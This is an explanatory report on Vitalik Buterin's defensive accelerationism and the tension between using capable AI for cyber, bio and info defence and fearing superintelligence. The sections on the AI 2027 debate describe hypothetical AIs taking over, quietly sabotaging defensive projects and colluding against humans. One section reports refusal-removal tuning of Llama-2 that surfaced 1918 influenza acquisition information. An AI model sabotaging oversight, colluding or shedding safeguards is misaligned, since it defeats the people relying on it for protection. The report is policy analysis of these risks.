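# Using AI for defence while treating AI as uniquely dangerous: the tension in defensive accelerationism (d/acc)

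## What d/acc asks of AI and what it fears from AI

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that people should speed up technology selectively, favouring inventions that protect people without concentrating power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, named it in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) reported that he was responding to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted renewed enthusiasm for technology and the markets that build it.

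Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm. He points out that the rise in life expectancy over the past century far exceeds even the temporary drops during the two world wars, and he thinks that delaying technology by a decade would do great harm. But he disagrees with Andreessen about technology's direction. He argues that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to make it recover, and that solar panels became cheap because people who worried about the climate spent decades paying for the research. In his view, the pursuit of profit alone would not have led people to those goals. The researcher Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired the essay but noted that Buterin never specifies what would have to change in markets to produce better choices.

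### The programme and its domains

The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential progress. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin describes what goes wrong when defence, decentralisation or acceleration is missing. Decentralised acceleration without defence is a scattered form of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology in general to go faster. He thinks that where attacking is easy, this leaves people exposed to catastrophe, or to someone who offers protection and then stays in charge for good. Defence without decentralisation means trusting a central authority to keep everyone safe, though that authority is often the source of the danger. He gives the example of Covid, where government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Defence without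 acceleration means slowing down, which gives up large benefits and works only until somebody cheats.

D/acc holds that defence and self-government support each other. Switzerland can leave most power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, while nothing similar developed on the open Eurasian steppe. The two places differ in their offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend in a given domain. Buterin wants inventions to shift this balance towards defence for everyone, as the Alps do for the Swiss.

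Buterin sorts the work into four domains. Large-scale physical defence is mostly about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Biodefence covers cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests and open-source vaccines. The other two domains, cyberdefence and info-defence, concern information, and he separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Protecting a digital wallet is cyberdefence because everyone agrees that a person who breaks into it is a thief. Info-defence deals with problems such as misinformation, where people disagree about what counts. His preferred tools for it include Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that displays a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve of it, and prediction markets, where people bet on what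 will happen.

### Choosing the order of inventions

Buterin tells effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, that d/acc re-brands an idea they already have, differential technology development, with more weight on liberal and democratic values. That idea is to speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, and Nielsen (2024) reprints the passage with comments in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom argues that if a technology has large commercial potential, some country or company will probably develop it despite a ban. But he thinks people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and sometimes in which order, so they should try to have vaccines, sensors and protective gear before biological weapons spread. Nielsen thinks Bostrom gives up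 on bans too quickly, because a ban can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase risk, and bringing forward technologies of three types, which one of the co-authors, Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates with everyday cases:

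- A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. Carbon capture makes a coal plant emit less.
- A defensive technology leaves the risky thing alone and reduces the harm it does. Sandberg's example is the seat belt.
- A substitute delivers the same benefit by a less risky route, as clean energy does for fossil fuel.

If an AI model can break into computers, a safety technology would change the model so that it refuses to or cannot. A defensive technology would harden the computers. A substitute would be a less general system that does the useful part of the model's work. Most d/acc effort goes into hardening, though Buterin also has views on how AI should be designed.

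d/acc assumes that somebody can tell in advance which technologies reduce risk. Buterin admits that the classification will be imperfect. He counts nuclear power as neutral, for example, although nuclear weapons favour attack. He thinks the principle is sound despite such borderline cases. Nielsen thinks they are a major problem, because funders are already spending money based on these labels. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield thought it would make an American first strike more likely, even though it looked purely defensive, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others have told him that they are obviously offensive.

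Part of the trouble is dual use, meaning that people can use the same technology to protect and to harm. Some writers hold that all deep knowledge is dual use, but a dual-use technology can still favour defence. For example, a software company can run a program that finds flaws in its product before release and repair them, while an attacker can run the same program afterwards on every customer who has not yet installed the repair. Whether the program shifts the balance towards offence or defence depends on who gets it first, how fast repairs reach users, and how many old machines are never repaired.

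Sandberg argues that differential development works best when a protective technology acts directly on one known problem. He says it works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and tend to be a mixture of good and bad. That warning applies to advanced AI, which is among the most general technologies.

### The AI exception

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin makes AI the one large exception to his optimism about technology. He describes it as a new type of mind that may overtake human intelligence and become the dominant species on the planet, and concludes that it deserves a caution that social media, aeroplanes and the printing press did not. He fears that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might kill everyone, whereas he thinks climate change, an artificial pandemic or even nuclear war would leave survivors to rebuild. If people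 did survive, they might live as something like pets, comfortable but without any real say over the future. He also sees a danger while humans still control AI. Old empires had limits because rulers could not watch everywhere and needed many people to obey them, but a small group with AI for surveillance and robots for an army could hold a country, or the world, indefinitely.

The exception also shaped his view of what defence is for. In the 2025 essay he wrote that an AI might take over the world by hacking our computers, creating a super-plague, or persuading us to trust it or to distrust one another. Cyberdefence, biodefence and info-defence, respectively, are meant to counter these threats. The protective technologies therefore have to guard against AI systems as well as people.

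### The work that defence gives to AI

Capable AI could do a good deal of the work in these domains.

In cyberdefence, a model reads source code, looks for flaws that an attacker could exploit, writes a repair and tests that the repaired program still runs. A more ambitious plan is to prove code correct through formal verification. People specify exactly what a program should do, and someone then constructs a mathematical proof that the program does it, which a simple program called a checker can confirm line by line. Writing these proofs by hand is slow and takes rare skill, so the hope is that AI will write them. People would still have to trust the checker and the specification, but they would not have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow.

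In biodefence, AI could help detect outbreaks and design vaccines. Software could search wastewater data, test results and public reports for patterns that are unusual for the season. Once laboratories have sequenced the pathogen's genome, a model could propose vaccine designs for scientists to make and test. Buterin sets a demanding target of one month from the start of a pandemic to vaccines that people can make locally, anywhere in the world.

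In info-defence, models could check claims against sources, draft corrections for people to rate, and help large groups find points of agreement. Buterin has suggested letting AIs trade in prediction markets, most of which attract too few human bettors to be informative. He also describes deep funding, a way of funding public projects in which a small human jury answers a random sample of questions about which projects matter most, and competing AI models answer the rest. The organisers give weight to the models that agree best with the jury.

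Large-scale physical defence asks least of AI, since stored food and local power supplies are useful without it.

Buterin says little about AI's defensive work in either essay. Apart from markets and funding, he mentions that AI can help build other technologies, and he imagines personal assistants in 2042 that check cryptographic proofs for their owners. His goals imply a larger role for AI, because a month is very little time to design a vaccine and there is far more old code than human experts could ever read.

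### The tension

Put as an argument, the difficulty is short:

1. To protect people in these domains, above all against attackers who have AI themselves, defenders need capable AI.
2. Building capable AI is what the AI exception warns against.
3. So either the exception gives way, and the need for defence becomes a reason to build what Buterin fears, or the defence gives way, and people accept weaker protection than they could have had.

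The claim that defenders need capable AI is much stronger in some fields than in others. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps clean the air in a room without AI, and a compartmented operating system contains an intrusion even if nobody used AI to check its code. The need looks strongest in cyberdefence, where attack and defence both consist largely of reading and writing code, which AI models can do. The claim about building capable AI has a different weakness, because the meaning of "capable AI" changes during the argument. The term covers both a model that can spot a common programming error and a superintelligence, but Buterin mainly fears superintelligence and AI controlled by a few rulers. His proposed solution relies on this difference, since he favours AI that works as a tool under close human direction over AI that acts on its own.

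The tension is older than d/acc. In his 2002 passage, Bostrom tells readers to hold back dangerous technologies, but he lists superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He grants that it has dangers, but argues that humanity will have to face them at some point anyway and that an early superintelligence could help with other risks. For example, it could shorten the period in which dangerous nanotechnology exists without good defences. Nielsen objects that this is far from obvious, because superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective. But he also writes that he is coming to find it at least plausible that protecting the world will require superintelligence, a prospect he calls unsettling.

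### Four levels of reliance

Whether the argument holds depends on what "relying on AI" means. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a script relies on AI, and so does a company that trains the strongest model in history, citing national security. This report uses its own scale, below, to separate four levels of reliance.

1. Using existing models. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software asks a model already on sale to look for memory errors in it. The volunteer adds nothing to what AI can do, although the fee helps to pay for the next model.
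2. Building narrow defensive tools. A bank's security team trains a small program on its own network records, to pick out traffic that looks like a break-in. The program can do nothing else. A thief who stole it would mainly learn what the bank fails to notice.
3. Adapting frontier models for defence. A developer takes a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time, trains it further on known flaws and their repairs, and offers it only to selected security teams. The general model existed before. The extra skill at finding flaws is new, and attackers would like to have it too.
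4. Advancing the frontier in order to defend. A developer trains a general model stronger than any before it, on the ground that defenders must have such a model before attackers do. Here the defensive project and the feared activity are the same thing.

The volunteer with the open-source software faces hardly any tension. It is most severe for the developer who pushes the frontier forward, who could justify the work only with a strong argument about what would happen otherwise. The cases between them depend on separability, the degree to which people can build or use a defensive ability without also advancing offensive or general AI ability. The bank's detector is highly separable. It is also a good example of a substitute in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense, if it works well enough that the bank doesn't need a general model.

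The levels are not fully independent. The strongest models that defenders can rent today advanced the frontier when their developers trained them, so a hospital that uses only models already on the market still depends on someone else's decision to advance the frontier. If attackers keep getting better models, last year's model may also stop being good enough. Defenders who were content with existing models would then have a reason to ask for adapted ones, and later for stronger ones. The strength of this pressure is an empirical question, and it probably differs between domains. For example, a virus does not get better at passing through an air filter when someone releases a new model.

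Concentrated power is a separate risk from accidents. Anyone can use an existing model, and many organisations can build a narrow tool, but only a handful of companies can train or adapt a frontier model. When such a company gives its best security model only to selected users, it decides who counts as a defender. That may be a sensible precaution against misuse, but it places a good deal of trust in a central actor, which Buterin designed d/acc to avoid.

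Published arguments can show what people believe and which assumptions their conclusions need, and formal models can show what follows from those assumptions. Neither can show how much a defensive project adds to the ability to attack. Tests of AI models, trials with people and engineering results can measure that effect under fixed conditions. Field records and incidents show what happened outside those conditions, but usually not what would have happened if nobody had built the AI.

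## How Vitalik Buterin reconciles the two

Buterin has given several answers to this problem since 2023, and they are not entirely consistent. At first he mostly said which kind of AI people should build. By 2025 he had also proposed ways to slow AI down, and had argued that people with good defences might survive even a hostile superintelligence.

### Tools before agents

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin distinguishes between AI as a tool and AI as a highly autonomous agent. Looking back in *d/acc*, he describes a three-stage path, which he says is far from original to him. The first stage is to build tools now. The second is to tighten the feedback between person and machine, using virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces. In the third, superintelligence would be a close combination of humans and machines, so humans would still have a say in what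 it does.

In a 2024 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Buterin used his own experience of drawing pictures with AI to explain the difference between two kinds of AI. Someone who wants to dazzle people can type a prompt and publish whatever comes out. Someone who wants a particular picture may need twenty rounds of erasing and redrawing, and has to judge the result each time. Buterin is keen on this second kind of AI and wants enthusiasts for acceleration to work on it, while he remains cautious about another kind.

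The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that the merger would last. He said engineers who wanted the fastest machine for flying from New York to London would not build it around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. He expected pure AI to outperform the hybrid similarly, and the competition that pushes companies to adopt AI would then push them to drop the human. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in the world often depends on politics and other social skills, which humans evolved to handle. Developers also train AI on huge amounts of human text and video, so in a sense they already build it around humans. But he granted that competition might remove the human later on. This is a serious weakness, because if agents outperform tools, people will have a reason to cross the line he draws between them, and in 2023 he had proposed nothing specific to stop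 them.

Buterin's second way of reconciling the two is d/acc's preference for technologies that protect better than they destroy. An air filter clearly meets this standard, but an AI that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had a perfect flaw-finder, every developer would run it before releasing anything, and attackers would have nothing left to find. However, this would not fix the older software that people already run. So in his plan, AI is mostly a tool for building other things that favour the defender, such as vaccines and secure code.

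Wiblin also raised an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who expects AI to speed up research in every direction and fears that one field in which attackers win could be enough to destroy the world. Buterin answered that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Cannons put an end to castles, yet he doubts that warfare as a whole clearly favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He was less confident about the transition, because sudden jumps in technology tempt people to gamble on using force. His historical answer works for ordinary disadvantages but is weaker against a weapon that could kill everyone, because strong defences in other domains could not make up for that loss.

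### The objection from short timelines

Buterin says that the most compelling argument against his first essay came from AI safety researchers. They said that building filters and secure software is a fine plan if strong AI is fifty years away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years later, speeding up beneficial technologies won't be enough, and governments will also have to slow down harmful ones with regulations that powerful people dislike.

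In the 2024 interview, his partial answer was that people should prepare for a wide range of timelines. He put some probability on five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred. He also argued that anyone who wants a delay should know what the extra time is for, and that long-term defensive work gives it a purpose. His estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction had fallen from about 10% to 8 or 9%, partly because AI seemed to him to have advanced less in the previous year than in the year before that.

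In *d/acc*, Buterin considers which regulations he would support in the harder case, where the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away. He admits that his 2023 essay contained only vague appeals not to build dangerous forms of superintelligence.

He begins with two reasons why such rules tend to fail. First, their thresholds can quickly go out of date. California's SB-1047 bill would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, and OpenAI's o1 shifted spending from training a model to running it. Second, he thinks that if superintelligence does cause a catastrophe, armed forces are the most likely culprits, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

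### Liability

His first proposal is liability, which means that people who cause legally recognised damage can be sued for it. Buterin likes it because it doesn't depend on guessing what next year's models will look like. He considers four groups who might pay:

- Users decide exactly what an AI does, so he thinks liability gives them the best incentives. A company that must pay for its AI's mistakes will prefer an AI that keeps checking with its staff. This pushes the market towards tools, or as he puts it, "mecha suits for the human mind".
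- Deployers, who offer AI as a service, usually have more money than an individual user and a good deal of influence over safety.
- Developers build the model and can make it safer or more dangerous. Those who release open-weight models lose control of them, but Buterin can accept that. He would treat liability as a tax on control, so people who keep control of what they build must use some of it for public purposes.
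- Owners and operators of equipment that an AI hijacks during a catastrophic attack would also pay. If an AI broke into a hospital's neglected servers and used them in the attack, the hospital could face a claim.

Liability for the fourth group is the most original part of the proposal. It fits d/acc well because it would give every organisation with a computer or a laboratory a reason to secure it now, without a central office deciding who needs protection. But liability works through fear of a later lawsuit, so it is a weak safeguard against an accident that nobody would survive. Buterin also concedes that it does nothing about armies and others who are above the law.

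### The soft pause and its weekly signatures

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks this cut could decide whether humans win a fast conflict with a runaway AI. He thinks one year of preparing as if for war could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

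Existing proposals would make owners register AI hardware and prove where it is. Buterin suggests something more automatic:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in every industrial-scale AI machine, but not in consumer laptops.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature, a code that only they can produce and that any chip can check. At least one of the three must have no military ties.
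3. The chip lets the machine run for the next week only if it receives all three signatures.
4. If a signature is missing, every machine in the scheme stops.

The signatures are the same for every device, so nobody can authorise one company's machines without authorising all the others. The chips could also require cryptographic proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, which would prevent secret authorisations. Inspectors could check random sites. Buterin sees the inconvenience of connecting every week as a benefit, because it would make people resist extending the scheme to their own computers.

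The design responds to a fear he had described to 80,000 Hours, that an institution strong enough to stop superintelligence might also be used against other technologies, such as the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, which he supports. A switch that can only turn everything off is much harder to abuse selectively. Exempting an army from a limit built into its chips is also harder than exempting it from a law. But governments would first have to agree to put the chips in military machines, and Buterin expects them to resist this kind of limit. Machines built before the scheme would be unaffected. And because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could stop the world's AI industry alone.

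The switch would also cut off defenders who rely on large models in data centres, such as security teams and laboratories designing vaccines. Air filters, finished secure software and small models on ordinary laptops would keep working. The pause therefore suits d/acc best if defenders have done most of their AI-heavy work before it starts. Buterin doesn't discuss this drawback, although it directly affects his plan to use AI for defence.

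Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. He expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years, and a system of weekly signatures won't be able to control every laptop. The regulations are meant to hold AI back until the defences are ready. This is his clearest reconciliation of the two positions, but it works only if the defences mature before the regulations stop working.

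### The argument over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies develop superhuman AI within a few years. In one ending, the fictional American company OpenBrain races against its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

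In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now, even though doctors in the same scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

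Buterin roughly estimates that, among biological defences, cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he suggests a range of 10 to 20. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he had imagined a plague in which each case infects 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one, the threshold between an outbreak that grows and one that dies out. A 10-fold reduction would leave each case infecting 1.8 people. By these estimates, the defences would greatly slow the plague but might not stop it. Buterin thinks much better figures are possible. He also argues that the defences need not guarantee victory, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. He admits that the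 measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

All of this rests on three conditions that he states himself:

- Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Buterin thinks this could go either way.
- Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Here he relies on developers finding the flaws first, and he expects secure hardware to become necessary as well. He returned to the software side in a 2026 essay on formal verification.
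- Consensus-1 must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin wants people to have an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them, and is only slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. If that can't reach everyone in time, he would start with politicians, civil servants and key programmers.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong the next day and answered it point by point. He agreed that one dominant AI would be dangerous, that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. His main objection was that the second-strongest AI would be hostile too. DeepCent's AI might be nearly as strong as the leading one, but DeepCent raced just as hard to build it. He imagines that by 2028 the leading companies have absorbed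 their rivals or driven them out of business, leaving only hostile AIs and their derivatives to build filters and loyal assistants. These AIs would sabotage anything that threatened their plans.

Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on the post, put the same point more generally. If a defence would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. He thought even thousands of competing companies might not help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

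The commenters then argued about whether people would notice. Tom Davidson suggested that employees ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another 50. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, they could treat that as evidence of sabotage and train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo thought a hostile AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered. He compared it to OpenAI, which could neglect the best reforms to its own governance without the public concluding that it was acting in bad faith. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's staff have far more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that this would matter if the whole company were suspicious, but in his scenario the leaders trust their AI.

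They also disagreed about what rival AIs would do. Finnveden expected several hostile superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson saw no reason why one shouldn't betray the others in return for a deal with humans, who have courts and other institutions to back up a promise. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answered that people could not enforce such a deal once the AI stopped needing them. Finnveden favoured offering deals, but he thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if that would be enough to keep them safe.

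### Which premise decides it

Buterin's argument requires several capable AIs that are independent of one another, while Kokotajlo assumes that the capable ones work as a bloc. The deciding question is whether at least one AI near the frontier is reliably on the side of the people it protects. The number of companies does not settle this, because ten companies could all produce AIs that are willing to work together against people. Even one trustworthy AI a few months behind the leader, however, might be very useful.

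If a trustworthy AI defender exists, Buterin has a strong case for keeping development spread out, because a merger of AI projects could eliminate the only such defender. If nobody has learned to build one, spreading AI around mostly gives people more systems they can't trust, and they can only hope that the systems work against one another. This makes alignment, the work of getting AIs to do what people intend, more central to d/acc than Buterin suggests when he lists it among several things that are "still good".

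The size of the lead matters too. Kokotajlo thinks that a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson disagrees that a six-month lag would be decisive, because even a superintelligence would need years to build factories and armies. In 2024 Buterin explained why a balance among many AIs could be unstable. If they all grow at the same exponential rate, the leader's relative advantage stays the same, but if growth speeds up as they improve, the advantage widens. Suppose one AI starts 10% ahead and each improves at a rate proportional to the square of its ability. By the time the follower is 10 times as capable as it was at the start, the leader is 11 times as capable as the follower. In 2025 Buterin made this balance a policy goal. He wants to slow the leader with a treaty on advanced hardware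 and help others keep up, and both measures are consistent with keeping the gap small.

Kokotajlo's argument is weakest against defences that people finish early. A hostile AI in 2029 can't sabotage the design of a filter that a school installed in 2026. But a country could survive the first attack and still lose. Kokotajlo points out that even if France's power grid resisted every hack, France would still face an army of robots from the combined factories of America and China. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubted that people would prepare early. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Although this is only one example, it shows that people may not build a defence even when they can.

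### Who builds the defender's AI

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that he would get stuck on who builds the loyal assistants and when. Buterin wants the second-strongest AI to almost match the strongest. Yet he does not think a developer's openness is enough to justify accelerating frontier AI, and he rejects the idea that well-meaning people should help an American laboratory win a race with China. He supports Public AI, an initiative to give the public and the operators of essential services access to capable models. The largest gap in his position is that he does not explain who would train models that could keep up with the strongest AI, or what would stop their developer from taking the lead.

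The defensive AI Buterin imagines in 2025 also looks less like a tool than the AI he recommended in 2023. An AI that refits the world's buildings in time to stop a plague can't wait for a person to approve each step. He is accepting the scenario's assumptions to show where they lead, but if defenders need AI that acts this quickly, they will have the same reason as everyone else to prefer agents to tools.

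In 2026 Buterin debated a critic from the opposite side, Guillaume Verdon, who founded the company Extropic and promotes effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. Their debate appears as a podcast in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The original broadcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, introduced Verdon's side as wanting progress as fast as possible and Buterin's as wanting more care, to avoid concentrated power and a loss of control. The two discussed whether to slow AI down, autonomous agents, AI that runs on people's own machines, and whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. D/acc depends on the answer to the last question, because it makes little sense to ask people to build defensive technologies first if they can't influence the order in which technologies arrive.

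People may use the defensive label for whatever they already wanted to build. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had some sympathy for this worry. He had watched AI companies promise to win the race responsibly, then become closed and push dangerous capabilities forward within about five years. He had seen a milder version in Ethereum. When he published a post in favour of some goal, developers would start describing their existing projects as part of it. He estimated that about 10% of the effect was changed behaviour and 90% was new descriptions of the old behaviour. His essays and interviews are good evidence of what he intends, but the effects of d/acc depend on what the people who adopt his language build.

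## Arguments about whether defensive AI can be separated from general AI progress

People who build defensive AI may also speed up the general AI that d/acc treats as dangerous. Michael Nielsen has come back to this problem several times since his notes on Buterin's first essay. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, counts d/acc among the efforts that take catastrophic technologies seriously. But he doubts that anyone can learn how to protect a complicated system without also learning how to damage it.

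### Nielsen's case against separation

Nielsen's central claim in *Which Future?* (2026) is that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world is dual use. He illustrates it with AI models that may one day design viruses. Doctors already use modified viruses in gene therapy to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. To make better ones, designers must learn to control how a virus spreads, how it gets past the immune system and how often it kills. Anyone who can adjust those properties to help a patient can often adjust them to cause harm. Similarly, quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons.

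This makes it hard to classify technologies as defensive or offensive. Besides missile shields and brain-computer interfaces, Nielsen mentions vaccines, which a government can withhold from an enemy population, and geoengineering. Some people see it as a remedy for climate change, while Bostrom warned against forms that would let one person alter the climate. Nielsen thinks the labels are often clear for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials. The labels are least reliable for new technologies, which funders most need to classify. He suggests that independent people regularly re-evaluate each line of work.

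Even when work is clearly defensive, someone has to pay for it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that markets supply safety well when the danger to customers is immediate and visible, as with aircraft crashes, but badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or falls on strangers, as with asbestos. Protection against pandemics is also hard to sell at its full value, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Nielsen thinks the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He finds d/acc's appeal to developers' values attractive but isn't sure it is strong enough to fix this problem. The problem also makes defensive AI harder to separate from general AI progress, because a company can usually earn more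 from a model that is better at everything than from one that only protects people.

Nielsen's most serious criticism concerns what he calls recipes for ruin, which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group could follow to cause a catastrophe for humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Some might be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technologies people had. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that d/acc seems very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the main long-term problem of how to avoid discovering them. He expects superintelligent AI to speed up their discovery, even if people built it to do good.

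He also argues that d/acc gives more power to the people who make technology, because it answers the dangers of technology with more technology. This objection would apply even to a defence with no spillover. Anyone may modify open-source software in principle, but few people have the skill or time, so a defence can be harmless and open and still leave most people dependent on its makers.

### The weakest premise

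Nielsen doesn't set out his case as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it like this:

1. Good defence requires a deep understanding of how the threatened system works.
2. People can use the same understanding to attack that system.
3. Defenders can't keep this understanding, or AI models that contain it, to themselves for long.
4. Some of the attacks it makes possible have no defence.
5. So AI research done for the sake of defence will eventually give attackers something that defenders cannot stop.

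The history of GPT-3 gives the third premise some support. When OpenAI released the model in 2020, people regarded it as huge and very expensive. Nielsen observes that four years later many open models were far better, and that some had cost relatively little to train.

The second premise is true in a weak sense, since somebody can probably find a harmful use for almost any deep science, but the argument also needs the harmful uses to be large compared with the protective ones. Nielsen admits in a footnote that his comparison with turning a dial is only a heuristic, and that it doesn't directly fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction that starts abruptly. He considers it an empirical question whether deeper understanding brings more good than bad. The premise can also look better supported than it is because "dual use" has a second meaning. Vaynman and Volpe write in *Dual Use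 Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, but they mean that it has civilian and military applications. A civilian lorry is dual use in this sense because an army can use it, but that doesn't show whether lorries favour attackers.

The fourth premise is the most uncertain. Nielsen describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance who thought recipes for ruin were extremely unlikely, and he concedes that neither of them could prove his view. A milder form of the argument holds without this premise, because defensive research could still help attackers more than defenders even if no single attack were unstoppable.

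The first premise is the weakest, because it is false for many good defences. Nielsen himself provides the best counterexample. By 2014 Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, building codes and alarms. These measures made buildings harder to burn rather than making matches safe, and a fire door doesn't teach anyone how to commit arson more effectively. Nielsen wants people to protect the world against biological threats in a similar way. The rest of the argument doesn't apply to defences that require no dangerous understanding.

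The premise is much more plausible for software, because repairing a flaw usually requires understanding it. It also holds for designing drugs against new viruses. So Nielsen's argument is strong in the fields where defenders most want capable AI, though it is weak where they hardly need it.

### Five places to separate defence from attack

Many defences besides air filters make poor weapons, even when AI helps to build them. A machine-checked proof that a program never reads outside its own memory gives an attacker nothing to exploit. A patch, or software repair, can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. But the patch itself can't break into anything, and the comparison becomes useless once everyone has installed the patch.

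The paper *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from dual use than Nielsen does. It treats advanced AI as generally neutral between attack and defence, with some exceptions, so the outcome depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. People can try to separate the two uses at five points:

- Knowledge. Scientists can decide not to find something out. Some researchers were working on basic elements of mirror life until many of them joined in publishing a warning in *Science* in 2024 and publicly abandoned the work, as Nielsen recounts. This is the only one of the five that would clearly help against a recipe for ruin with no defence.
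- Training data. Developers can leave dangerous material out. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, on about 128,000 genomes but excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The finished model does extremely badly when someone asks it for viruses that infect humans. But the institute released the model openly, and its developers warn that further training may get around the exclusion. Nielsen thinks this would be quick and easy, a claim that experiments can test.
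- The model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests. The biologist Kevin Esvelt's group asked people to use two versions of the language model Llama-2-70B to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The standard version usually refused. A version tuned to remove refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. Nielsen adds that they could have found it in other ways, though perhaps more slowly.
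- Access. Suppliers can choose whom to serve. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which do roughly 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, check both their customers and the sequences they order. A dangerous design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, so this check could work even if the AI that produced the design had no safeguards. However, the checks are voluntary, and Nielsen considers the present screening rudimentary.
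- Timing. Defenders can get an ability first and use their lead to prepare. A lead can last for years if the technology is hard to copy. The Dutch company ASML has close to a monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China since 2018. Nielsen thinks that copying its technology might take well over a decade.

Each of these approaches has drawbacks. Scientists who avoid a field lose its benefits along with its dangers. Giving defenders a head start preserves the benefits, but the head start eventually runs out. Access controls last longer, but somebody has to decide who gets access. Data exclusion and narrow models are attractive for d/acc because they don't need a permanent gatekeeper, but they are the least useful to a defender who needs to understand the attack.

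### How using an existing model can still cause spillover

Nielsen's example of capability spillover is alignment research. Techniques that make a chatbot do what its users want reduce some real risks, but they also make it a better product, which brings in money and makes it commercially easier to build superintelligence. Defensive AI can have a similar effect through several routes, even at level 1, where a defender only uses a model that already exists.

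The most obvious way defensive AI contributes to general AI progress is through revenue. Nielsen points out that sales of fairly harmless early systems can pay for later, much more dangerous ones. One volunteer's subscription hardly matters, but if a government buys AI security for all its hospitals, investors have a better reason to fund the next training run. A defender who runs an old open-weight model on her own computer pays its developer nothing.

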